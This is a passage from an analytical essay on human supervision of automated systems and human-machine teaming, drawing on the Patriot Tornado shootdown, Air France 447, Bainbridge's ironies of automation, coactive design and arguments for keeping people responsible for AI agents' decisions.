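The crew had also followed their rules of engagement. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But if a real missile had been coming, waiting could have killed them.

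Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported.

The Tornado case supports Bainbridge's point that designers often give a decision to a computer because people cannot make it well or quickly enough, and then ask a person to check it. At best, that person can judge whether the answer looks acceptable, as it did to the Patriot crew. The case is poor evidence for her point that automation erodes manual skill, because nobody had to aim or fly anything by hand.

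### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crew, its pilots had to take over. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. The final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence of events:

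| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot took the controls and raised the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the copilot flying went on raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, the speed readings became invalid, and the stall warning stopped |
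| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The copilot flying lowered the nose, the speed readings returned, and the stall warning started again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ended |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The copilots had false speed readings at first, but about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, all three speed displays agreed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. A gauge for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air would have shown the stall directly, but the cockpit didn't have one.

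The warning then became misleading. It stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot who did not already know the aircraft had stalled could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The copilot's early movements resemble those of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator. He moved the control almost fully from side to side to stop the aircraft rolling, and raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 within about ten seconds. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but with only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Airline pilots normally leave the cruise to the autopilot, so he had probably had little recent practice flying by hand at high altitude.

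All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator in the previous year or so. One exercise was evidently not enough to prepare them for that night, but nobody can tell from a single accident how much more practice they would have needed.

Some causes of the Air France 447 accident lay outside the pilots' supervision. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The flight computers also switched to control rules that lacked the usual protection against stalling. The BEA, as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), put these events first in its sequence of causes and also named "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

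Pilots who had been flying by hand would have had the same blocked probes and false readings, but they would also have had a recent feel for the controls and known how the aircraft was responding just before the readings failed. Although the accident fits the out-of-the-loop account well, it cannot show how much of the crew's difficulty came from automation rather than from surprise, misleading instruments or gaps in training.

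### Practice and skill loss

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. Where this is impractical, they can practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to provide intelligence.

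A recent study of doctors provides evidence that experts can lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

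The doctors were experienced, so a failure to learn the skill in the first place does not explain the drop. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and the mix of patients, the doctors' workload or something else may have changed between the two periods. The drop is a strong reason to test for skill loss, but it does not prove that the software caused the drop.

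In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents. They cite research in which software developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, and they warn that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills to do it alone. Their position paper brings together other people's findings. Much of the evidence concerns overreliance or reduced critical thinking and does not directly measure how well someone takes over after months of using an agent.

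A doctor who does one examination in five without the software may keep their skills, but the patients in those examinations lose whatever benefit the software brings. This trade-off is easier to justify if doctors will sometimes have to work without the software, or need their own skill to catch its mistakes.

### Designing for the handover

Another remedy is to automate less, so that people keep making some of the decisions. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for intermediate automation as mixed. Onnasch's group found no threshold below which adding automation brings benefits without risk. When recovery from a failure is a serious concern, they recommended involving people in choosing and carrying out actions.

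A designer can weigh the gain against the loss. Suppose that a more automated system saves 1 unit of cost each time it works, and adds 50 units each time it fails because people recover less well. If it fails in a share *q* of cases, the extra automation pays off when:

(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 50

*q* < 1/51

The designer should therefore add the automation if it will fail in less than about 2% of cases. Onnasch's group compared rankings rather than effect sizes, so the designer cannot get the costs from the meta-analysis and would have to measure them for the particular system.

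Keeping people involved can also give them more work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

Better displays could help people take over without reducing what the machine does. Lecture slides from NASA recommend transparency, or showing people what the automation is doing, to soften the effects of a failure. In the leaking tank, for example, a display of the inlet valve would show it opening further each hour while the level stayed the same. A Patriot display that listed the reasons for a classification might have shown the crew that the computer had already counted the missing reply.

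Bainbridge doubted that displays would be enough. Operators tend not to watch a display if the machine rarely fails, and a computer that can work out what the readings should be can compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm. Operators may even learn less about the process from a display that is very easy to read, because they do not have to think about what it shows. Those who depend on it could be in trouble if it disappears in an emergency.

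If a process can stop safely and without much loss, the machine can shut it down and nobody has to take over in a hurry. A driverless car can often pull over and wait for help, although many stopped cars can block a street, as they did in San Francisco. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a Patriot crew can safely hold its fire only if the target is not a missile.

When a system cannot be stopped, a well-practised response can give its operators more time. On Air France 447, keeping the nose angle and engine thrust close to their earlier settings would probably have kept the aircraft flying steadily while the speed readings recovered. This works only if people have long enough to recognise the problem and respond. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge concluded that engineers must provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that they should not build the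 system if they cannot do so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

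## What synergy and joint work mean

Bainbridge's remedies are meant to keep people able to take over from a machine. Researchers in the rival tradition hope that a person and a machine can do better together than either could alone. They describe this hope with the words "synergy", "teaming" and "joint system", which mean different things. Synergy is a measurable result. Teaming is a way of working in which person and machine adjust to each other. A joint system is the person and the machine studied as one unit.

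Synergy and teaming can each occur without the other. Suppose a doctor and a program score the same X-rays separately, and a clerk averages their scores. If the average is more accurate than either set of scores, the hospital has synergy without teaming, because the doctor and the program never interacted. If another doctor discusses every X-ray with a program and becomes less accurate, the hospital has teaming without synergy. A researcher could study either arrangement as a joint system.

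### Beating the better of the two

Augmentation means that a person and a machine together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better than either one alone. Suppose a person classifies 80% of cases correctly and a machine 85%. If together they get 83% right, that is augmentation but not synergy. If they get 90% right, it is both.

The hospital would gain two percentage points of accuracy by replacing the pair, which is 83% accurate, with the machine alone. Augmentation is therefore the right test when a person has to do the job, for instance because the law requires a doctor to decide. If the machine could do the job alone, the hospital should require synergy or have a reason other than accuracy for keeping the person. When the person is more accurate than the machine, the two tests are the same.

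The best result a pair can achieve depends on how often they are wrong about the same case. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 68% | 12% |
| Person wrong | 17% | 3% |

In 29% of cases, exactly one of them is right. Someone who always chose the right answer in those cases would be correct 68% + 29% = 97% of the time. Choosing between the answers can't help in the remaining 3%, where neither is right.

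Real choosers are not perfect. If *s* is the share of those 29% of cases in which the chooser picks the right answer, then:

accuracy of the pair = 68% + *s* × 29%

If a coin toss settles disagreements between the person and the machine, *s* is one half and accuracy is 82.5%. This already counts as augmentation, although the coin adds no knowledge, because it sometimes replaces the person's answer with that of a more accurate machine. Always siding with the machine gives 85%, so the chooser has to be right in more than 59% of disagreements to achieve synergy, and in about 76% to reach 90%.

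The person choosing is usually the one whose answer is in dispute. They have to recognise which of their own answers are wrong, often using the same knowledge that led them to those answers. Someone who always trusts their own judgement stays at 80%.

Errors are also rarely independent. For example, a blurred X-ray is hard for both doctor and program. Suppose the person and machine keep the same individual accuracies but are both wrong in 10% of cases instead of 3%. Both are then right in 75% of cases, only the machine is right in 10%, and only the person is right in 5%. The ceiling falls to 90%, and to achieve synergy the chooser must now choose correctly in more than two thirds of the cases where just one of them is right. If the person is wrong whenever the machine is, no way of choosing can produce synergy.

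Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When there are only two possible answers, an answer that both the person and the machine give is right 96% of the time if their errors are independent, but 88% of the time with the shared errors above. People who see the machine's answer before forming their own may add to the shared errors, because they tend to follow wrong advice.

The 97% ceiling applies only to choosing between two finished answers. When a question has many possible answers, a pair may find one that neither would have found alone. For example, a program might point out a faint shadow, and the doctor might remember an old operation that explains it. The clerk who averages scores cannot produce such an answer, which is a reason to study how person and machine work together.

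### Symbiosis and complementarity

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave an early account of such a partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovaries, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become as closely coupled, and that together they would think in ways no human brain ever had.

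In 1957 Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see what they showed. Licklider acknowledged that he had studied only himself, but his findings suggested that a computer could do most of the work surrounding his decisions.

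The computers of the time could not work jointly with people, because users had to specify every step in advance. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The battle is over by the time the computer prints its results the next week, and those are 20 feet of numbers suggesting a tactic to simulate. Licklider wanted a computer that people could question, correct and question again while they were still working out what the problem was.

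Licklider contrasted symbiosis with "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The partners in symbiosis were still unequal, since people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. In supervisory control the person also sets the goals. But Ferrell and Sheridan's operator decides what the arm should do and then instructs it, whereas Licklider's user relies on the computer to help decide.

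Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and wrote that the years of symbiosis might number "10 or 500". A better machine leaves less room for synergy. If the machine's accuracy rises to 99% while the person's stays at 80%, and their errors are independent, only the person is right in 0.8% of cases and only the machine in 19.8%. The chooser must then pick correctly in more than 96% of those cases to improve on the machine. Accuracy is measured against goals, and the person may still be needed to set them.

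In a 1963 article, Nehemiah Jordan objected that comparing people with machines tends to remove the person, and argued that the two are complementary, not comparable. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should ask how to combine them in a task instead of which one does it better. For instance, an infusion pump delivers a drug steadily while a nurse notices when the patient sits up.

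Jordan's argument gives a reason to expect synergy, but each human-machine pair still has to demonstrate it. In the accuracy table, the person complements the machine only in the 12% of cases where the person is right and the machine is wrong. A designer who assumes people are flexible without measuring this figure may find it is close to zero.

### What a duet requires

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets out what partners must do to work together, which neither Licklider nor Jordan did. It draws on the psychologist Herbert Clark's studies of conversation, and defines joint activity as activity in which the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms are therefore not performing a duet, and two researchers who each write half a paper and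 then simply join the halves are working in parallel.

One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and is going somewhere near his home, so he follows her. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four requirements for joint activity, and the convoy can illustrate each:

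- **An agreement to work together, which they call the Basic Compact.** Alice and Bob both accept the convoy, and each will tell the other before leaving it.
- **Mutual predictability.** If Alice turns down one side street after another, Bob may think that she is lost and give up.
- **Mutual directability.** If Bob flashes his lights, Alice slows down.
- **Common ground, or the relevant knowledge and assumptions that they share.** Both know who is leading and where Bob will recognise the roads.

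The two drivers do not need the same destination, but they must give up some of their own preferences. Alice drives more slowly than she would alone and avoids a shorter but more complicated route. Coordination therefore gets her home later than driving by herself would.

Klein and colleagues did not think any machine that existed or was in prospect in 2004 could fully enter into such an agreement. They imagined machines might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting instructions literally and missing nuances. They also saw a conflict between two qualities a partner needs. A machine that keeps adjusting to its operator becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adjust to it.

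A designer can check what a machine does, for instance whether it warns people before it stops doing its part, without settling whether it can intend anything. Cila (2022) takes a similar approach in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity to identify practical design issues, such as how an agent should offer or ask for help.

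Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, use Clark's comparison of a solo with a duet to explain why a capable machine can still be a poor partner. A solo pianist can slow down at any point, but in a duet, even if the notes are the same, the pianist has to signal the change, and the other player has to notice the signal and be able to follow. Johnson and Vera conclude that designers cannot build a machine for solo work and add teamwork afterwards, because the need to coordinate affects which abilities the machine should have.

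### The pair as one unit

In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed that engineers treat a person and a machine as a single system that thinks and acts, which they later called a joint cognitive system. An analyst asks what the two do together and whether they can keep the process under control when something disturbs it, rather than describing the person, the machine and the messages between them separately.

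In Bainbridge's leaking tank example, an analyst who examined only the controller or only the operator would find no error, even though the two together were gradually losing the ability to control the tank.

Analysts have to decide where a joint cognitive system ends. Hollnagel and Woods suggested including anything that is important for keeping control and that the system can control. For a pilot and an aircraft, the system includes the engines but not the weather. For an airline, the system might also include dispatchers, who can reroute flights, and maintenance crews.

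A wider boundary can reveal causes that a narrow one leaves out. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado had to consider the aircraft's identification equipment and the planners of its route as well as the Patriot crew and their computer. But if the boundary is wide enough, almost any accident counts as a failure of the whole system, and an engineer can't tell from that what to change. This fits De Winter and Dodou's complaint that such theories are too loose to test.

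A person and a machine can be treated as one unit, a joint cognitive system, even when they cooperate badly. The crew and aircraft of Air France 447 formed such a system, and it lost control. The concept is an alternative to studying the supervisor and the machine separately. It does not replace supervision as a way of running a process, because every supervised machine is already part of a joint cognitive system.

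Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, drew two design requirements from this tradition. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. For the leaking tank, the valve display would meet the first requirement, and a way to reset the valve would meet the second.

### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these requirements into a method for engineers, which starts from the interdependence of person and machine. Some interdependence is "hard", meaning that the work cannot go on without it. For example, a robot that cannot open doors needs someone to open them. Other interdependence is "soft", meaning that the help is useful but not necessary. A colleague who says "I'm running late" helps others plan better, though they could manage without knowing.

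An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also called *Coactive Design*, describes a pilot study in which twelve people worked in teams to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in. They could have finished without telling one another where blocks were or how they were getting on, but such messages typically made up about 60% of what they said. The teams contained no machines, and the researchers drew no firm conclusions, but the study suggests that people often offer soft help, even in a very simple task.

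Johnson and colleagues ask three things of each party. Observability means others can see the relevant parts of its state and knowledge. Predictability means others can rely on its actions when planning their own. Directability means others can influence what it does. These requirements apply in both directions, so the machine should also be able to take account of the person.

They illustrate these with a robot that the engineer Terrence Fong designed in 2001. It could avoid obstacles but was unreliable at judging which ones it could drive over. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The picture made the obstacle observable, and the answer directed the robot. The person could also predict that the robot would ask before driving on. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so the interdependence was soft.

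To find such opportunities, the engineer breaks a task into steps and draws up a table. For each step it records how well one party can do the work and whether the other could help. Johnson and colleagues did this for a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up a hose. A remote operator saw what the robot's sensors detected, with a delay of at least half a second. A simplified version of their analysis looks like this:

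| Step | The robot alone | What the operator can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each footstep | Has to balance by itself | Very little, because of the delay | Reliable walking |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Recognises it easily | A picture, and a way to mark the hose's position for the robot |
| Place the hand | Sometimes gets it wrong | Corrections | A preview of the arm's position, and a way to change it |
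| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Can judge it from the right angle | A view that the hand does not block, and a way to try again |

A designer using Fitts's list would give hose recognition to the person, walking to the robot, and perhaps hand placement to whichever was more accurate. The interdependence table leads to a different choice for hand placement. Johnson and colleagues let both attempt it, since neither the person nor the robot was fully reliable. The operator dragged a virtual arm into position on the screen, and it turned from green to red if the real arm could not reach. Operators gave 99% of their arm commands this way. For the other 1% they moved single joints, and three of the five hose runs would have failed without that option.

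The hose was one of three tasks in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Johnson's team came first of 26 teams with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runners-up scored 39. The result shows that coactive design can work, but not how much it contributed, because the teams differed in much more than their design method and the winners had invented the method.

### Four machines on the line

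Johnson and colleagues present supervisory control as an approach in which people allocate tasks to machines and then monitor them. That is a little unfair to SUPERMAN, the MIT arm that removed nuts, whose warning beeps and manual override already made it somewhat observable and directable. To see where supervision ends and joint work begins, it helps to ask who sets the goal, who adapts to whom, and who monitors whom. Four machines give different answers:

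| Machine | Who sets the goal | Who adapts | Who monitors whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | The pilot | The autopilot adapts to the air, and the pilot to the autopilot | The pilot monitors the autopilot |
| Steering wheel that pushes back | The driver picks the route, and the designer sets the car's target in the lane | The driver, and the car if its designer allows for it | Each responds to the other's force |
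| Arm that chooses among taught plans | The operator | The arm adapts to the object | The operator monitors the arm |
| Assistant that questions instructions | The user, after hearing any objection | Both | Both |

An autopilot responds to gusts, but not to how busy the pilot is or what the pilot has noticed. Johnson and colleagues describe flight automation as completely unaware of the people who share responsibility with it. Flying with an autopilot is like playing along with a recording, because only the musician can adjust.

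An autopilot can also hide trouble, as the leaking tank's controller did. In an example from Klein and colleagues, ice builds up on one wing more than the other, and the automation compensates without showing the crew. An autopilot that reported how much it was compensating would be a better partner, but the pilot would still be supervising it, because the pilot would do all the adapting.

Suppose a car's lane-keeping system applies a turning force of 4 newton metres to the steering wheel for every metre the car is off the centre of its lane. A driver who moves half a metre over to pass a cyclist must hold the wheel against a turning force of 2 newton metres. The driver can feel the system steering back towards the centre, and the car's path depends on both the driver's force and the system's.

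The driver acts continuously instead of giving occasional instructions, so this is not supervisory control. It meets the criterion of interdependence, but a wheel that follows a fixed rule will push towards the centre for as long as the driver stays beside the cyclist. If the designer makes the force fade when the driver keeps resisting, the car adapts to the driver as well. The designer then has to ensure that the force does not also fade when a driver has slumped against the wheel.

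A hypothetical version of SUPERMAN has an arm with several programs for removing a nut, and it picks one after measuring how stiff the nut is. Its operator taught it every plan and set the goal, and its choice depends on the nut, not on the operator. This is supervision with a more capable inner loop, though the arm may look more independent than an autopilot because it makes a choice.

Taught plans can also become part of joint work, as Johnson and colleagues found with the hose. They first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it. The replay often failed, because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. Next they let the operator step through the recording and preview each movement, but any error still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step.

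During the contest's five hose runs, the team used 50 of these recordings. Half ran without intervention, and operators made about seven corrections per run. Eight recordings failed, and the team recovered every time. The plans were as fixed as SUPERMAN's, but the operator could now contribute partway through one. The help went only one way, since the robot did not check for the operator's mistakes. The two would be working together more closely if the robot chose its plan based on what the operator was doing, for instance by holding the bolt still when the operator turned the nut.

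**The assistant that questions its instructions.** Suppose a user tells a software assistant to free up space by deleting every file more than five years old. The assistant finds tax records among them, points this out, and suggests deleting some large duplicate videos instead. Fong's robot asked for a fact it needed to carry out its instructions, whereas this assistant questions whether the instruction serves the user's purpose, so it has to check the user's work as well as its own. Klein and colleagues call this goal negotiation and count it among the abilities a machine needs to be a team player.

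The assistant can also be a nuisance if the user must justify every instruction, because deleting the files by hand may be quicker. Klein and colleagues expect all members of a team to limit the effort that coordination takes. The designer must also decide what happens if the user does not reply. Fong's robot could reasonably drive on after a while, but an assistant that is about to delete tax records should wait.

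Of the four machines, the assistant comes closest to meeting the conditions for a duet. It is also under supervisory control, because the user gives occasional instructions, the assistant carries them out by itself, and the user has the final say. The definition of supervisory control doesn't rule out a computer that raises objections, although Johnson and colleagues read Sheridan and Verplank's levels as leaving no place for one, since only the person can ask for options and only the computer reports back. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy hoped for a computer that would model its supervisor's preferences, and an assistant would need such a model to notice that an instruction conflicts with those preferences.

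## Why supervisory control centres on guiding the machine

An assistant that questions its instructions fits the definition of supervisory control. Yet Ferrell, Sheridan and the engineers who followed them wrote mostly about how a person can direct a machine, and much less about how the machine might improve the person's plans. Nobody set out the reasons for this in one place, but the early work contains most of what is needed to rebuild them as an argument:

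1. The problem was to control a process that the person could not reach.
2. The person was to the machine as a manager is to staff, so authority ran one way.
3. The machine could act alone only briefly and in restricted conditions, so it needed instructions.
4. A person had to answer for the outcome, and so needed the power to decide it.
5. Engineers judged success by what happened to the process.

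If all this is true, engineers should concentrate on helping the person guide the machine. But the reasons engineers did this in the 1960s may not justify doing it today.

### A process out of reach

An operator on Earth who wants a rock from the Moon uses a robotic arm as a means to that goal. Ferrell and Sheridan's difficulty was the distance between the operator and the arm, so they asked how to send it instructions and get reports back. The arm had no goals to reconcile with the operator's, and little to contribute beyond its sensor readings.

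This explains where the idea came from, but not why it stayed the same for autopilots and software assistants, where distance hardly matters.

Distance and speed are still good reasons to let a machine run the inner loop. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) names three situations in which armed forces want machines that can act without continuous control: the radio link fails or the enemy jams it, events move too fast for a human operator, or there are more robots than people to steer them.

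A communication delay rules out steering by hand but still allows discussion. People negotiated by letter when replies took weeks, and a robotic arm on the Moon could propose a different rock and get an answer in less than three seconds. The machine has to do the fast work in such cases, but the delay is no reason to limit the person to giving orders, because either party could contribute to the planning.

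### A manager and staff

Sheridan and Hennessy traced the name "supervisory control" to the similarity between supervising staff and supervising machines. They placed two parts of a system on different levels if control passes only one way between them. Goals pass down, while information about resources and limits passes up. In Sheridan's history of the field, the computer's intelligence likewise has a "subordinate role".

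Suppose a plant supervisor orders a tank filled by noon, and the pump's controller reports that the tank cannot be full before one o'clock. The supervisor can accept the delay or open a second inlet. The controller cannot suggest using another tank, and an engineer who thinks of the plant as a chain of command has little reason to add that ability.

The analogy with human management can inspire a design but not justify it, and it depends on the kind of manager the designer has in mind. Sheridan wrote that tight, inflexible organisation often inhibits human creativity. Many people who had analysed industrial accidents believed that operators with more freedom would have worked out themselves what was going wrong. If a strict hierarchy wastes what human staff know, a designer should hesitate to copy it for a machine that has something useful to contribute.

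A person can also have authority over a machine and still be influenced by it. Similarly, a patient may refuse any operation, but the surgeon's advice strongly affects the decision. Sheridan and Hennessy allowed for this, because their computer could mainly carry out commands, mainly interpret information and give advice, or do both. The manager analogy supports giving the person the final decision, but not preventing the machine from giving advice first.

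### Machines that could act alone only briefly

In Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 definition of supervisory control, the remote device decides and acts by itself only for short periods and under restricted conditions. They saw some appeal in fully autonomous robots for unusual undersea jobs, but no such robots existed and engineers did not know how to build them. Failures at sea were also expensive, which called for cautious design. Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed adding modest computer help to remotely operated arms and leaving at least the higher-level planning and decisions to people.

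That was a sound reason in 1978, when SUPERMAN could unscrew a nut but could not find one. It is much weaker now that an AI agent can plan, write and test a piece of software before its user checks on it again. Tsamados and colleagues argue that the autonomy of modern AI directly conflicts with the assumptions of supervisory control.

More capable machines still need guidance, but the reasons change. A machine that works alone for an hour needs fewer instructions than one that works alone for ten seconds, but if it has misunderstood the job, it can do damage for the whole hour. It may also have information that the person lacks, so a designer who gives it no way to object loses more than SUPERMAN's designers did.

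Sheridan and Verplank foresaw that computers would take over some human functions, that people would face greater demands in others, and that people and computers would need better ways to interact. They treated the machine's limits as a fact about their own time, so someone who thinks today's machines no longer have those limits is not necessarily disagreeing with them.

### Someone has to answer for the outcome

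The argument from responsibility applies however capable the machine is. When a machine does harm, somebody should answer for it. The machine cannot, because a court cannot usefully fine or imprison an autopilot. It is fair to hold a person responsible only for what they could control, so a person must control the machine.

Tsamados and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk that a person might control. The system may perform badly, for instance by malfunctioning, or it may do something unlawful or wrong even if it works as designed. Reducing one risk can make it harder to reduce the other, because an operator may have to stop a system that is working well to check whether it should be doing the job at all. Tsamados and colleagues think existing approaches tend to favour performance, partly because legal and moral risks are harder to define in practice.

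Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a decision of this second kind, recounted by a US colonel who had fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, move in and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. To choose, they must weigh their own safety, any civilians' safety and the threat from the fighters against one another. Van Diggelen and colleagues want a person to make every such decision, though a machine may carry it out and may do other work by itself, such as navigating terrain.

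It is hard to draw the line between a machine that carries out a human decision and one that makes its own. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship depends more on its own interpretation, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat does so even more. At some point the machine is making the decision, but experts have to judge where that point is.

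Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that they have control, either. Suppose a car suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic, with no time to understand the situation. If the car crashes, people may blame the driver for a fault in the design. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare the driver to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a collision. The crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar position, with about a minute to decide and little information beyond what their computer gave them.

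Tsamados and colleagues add that operators who feel less in control may also feel less responsible. Sheridan similarly warned that operators might abandon responsibility for what a remote machine does. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that a person's responsibility should shrink along with their ability to control the system. An employer who wants someone to answer for the outcome must therefore give that person the time, information and authority to affect it.

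Responsibility is the best of the five reasons for keeping a person in charge today. It supports giving that person the final decision, but not preventing the machine from contributing to it. When the assistant pointed out the tax records, its user became better informed and remained just as responsible for deleting them.

### Measuring the process or the pair

According to Sheridan, analysts were once happy to take a system's goals as given and measure performance against them. Sheridan and Hennessy thought that designers might aspire to the standards of formal control theory, which requires equations for the process and a formula that scores each result. A simple formula of this kind is:

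cost = *a* × (average squared error) + *b* × (energy used)

Here *a* and *b* set how much each kind of cost matters. Suppose two aircraft hold their altitude equally well and use the same fuel while ice builds up on their wings. One pilot knows that the autopilot is compensating for the ice, and the other does not. Both flights get the same score, although the second pilot will be in much more trouble if the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects.

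However, a score for the process is also a score for the pair, because the person and the machine produced the result together. To test for synergy, a researcher also needs to know how well each would have done alone. Brooks and Sheridan compared supervision with manual control, but they could not test SUPERMAN alone because it was unable to do the whole job by itself. When a machine scores zero alone, any arrangement that outperforms the person alone also outperforms the better of the two, so the early researchers had little reason to treat synergy as a separate question.

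Engineers had sometimes considered the person and machine together. In 1965 Duane McRuer and colleagues reported that people adapt to whatever they are controlling, in a way that keeps the combined behaviour of person and machine roughly constant. Suppose a pilot moves the control column 1 centimetre for each degree of error, and each centimetre turns the aircraft by 3 degrees a second. Together they correct at 1 × 3 = 3 degrees a second for each degree of error. If the aircraft responds twice as strongly, the pilot learns to move the column half as far, and they still correct at 0.5 × 6 = 3 degrees a second. Sheridan concluded from this that engineers should model the person and machine together, not the person alone.

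This model no longer worked under supervisory control, because once a computer ran the inner loop, engineers had no human response to multiply by the machine's. The person now planned, set goals and taught the computer, and nobody had equations for that. Sheridan thought the new systems were essentially impossible to evaluate, because supervisors cannot say exactly what their goals are. Engineers kept measuring the process, plausibly because it was the part they still knew how to measure.

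That is a poor reason to continue, because Sheridan and Hennessy had already proposed several levels of measurement in 1984, from reaction times and errors at the bottom, through productivity, to job satisfaction. They also wanted researchers to reconstruct what an operator knew and expected at each decision instead of judging only the outcome. An analyst who did this would notice the difference between the two pilots.

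### Where the traditions overlap

Some of the evidence counts against a sharp contrast between supervising a machine and working together with it. In the essay *Automation*, Sheridan, the researcher most closely associated with supervisory control, wrote that some combination of people and automatic machines "working together is better than either by itself". He added that the person usually complements the machine by supervising it. Sheridan therefore saw supervision as a way to get a good combined result. The essay contains no measurements to support the claim that the combination is better, and a designer would still have to test it for each person and machine.

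Sheridan and Verplank's idea of a computer that extends a person's abilities is also closer to partnership than to management.

The two traditions were in contact from the start and shared people as well as ideas. Sheridan and Hennessy's report came out of a two-day workshop in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983. One of the nine experts there was David Woods, who proposed the joint cognitive system with Erik Hollnagel in the same year. The report discusses how to model "the human-machine cognitive system in supervisory control", though Woods may not have agreed with everything in it.

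The two traditions therefore differ mostly in emphasis. Researchers in both wanted machines that inform and advise people, and both expected people and machines to do better together than either would alone. But the emphasis matters in practice because engineers tend to build what they study. Sheridan and Verplank listed what a computer might do for a person, but not what a person might do for a computer partway through a job, and their scheme has no role for a computer that checks whether the person's goal makes sense. Johnson and colleagues ask at every step what each party could do for the other.

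### Negative and positive control

Tsamados and colleagues argue that a supervisor intervenes only to correct a system when something goes wrong, which they call negative control. They think this was enough for older machines, but that people also need positive control to make good use of AI systems built on foundation models, which are models trained on vast datasets for many different tasks. In positive control, the person contributes to the system's behaviour throughout the work, which both improves the result and keeps the person in control.

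Suppose a naval analyst asks an AI system to summarise a week of reports on ship movements. Under negative control, the analyst corrects mistakes in the finished summary. Under positive control, the system reports early on that two sources disagree, the analyst explains that one is often late, and the system changes how it uses that source in the rest of the summary.

Tsamados and colleagues list four requirements for this kind of collaboration, which the analyst's work can illustrate:

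- **A shared picture of the task.** Both parties know what the summary is for and what each of them does badly.
- **Communication in both directions.** The system reports its doubts, and the analyst mentions being short of time.
- **Commitment.** The system agrees not to change its list of sources while the analyst checks it. If the list then changes, the analyst knows that there is a fault or an attack.
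- **Conventions.** After a few weeks, both take "routine traffic" to exclude fishing boats.

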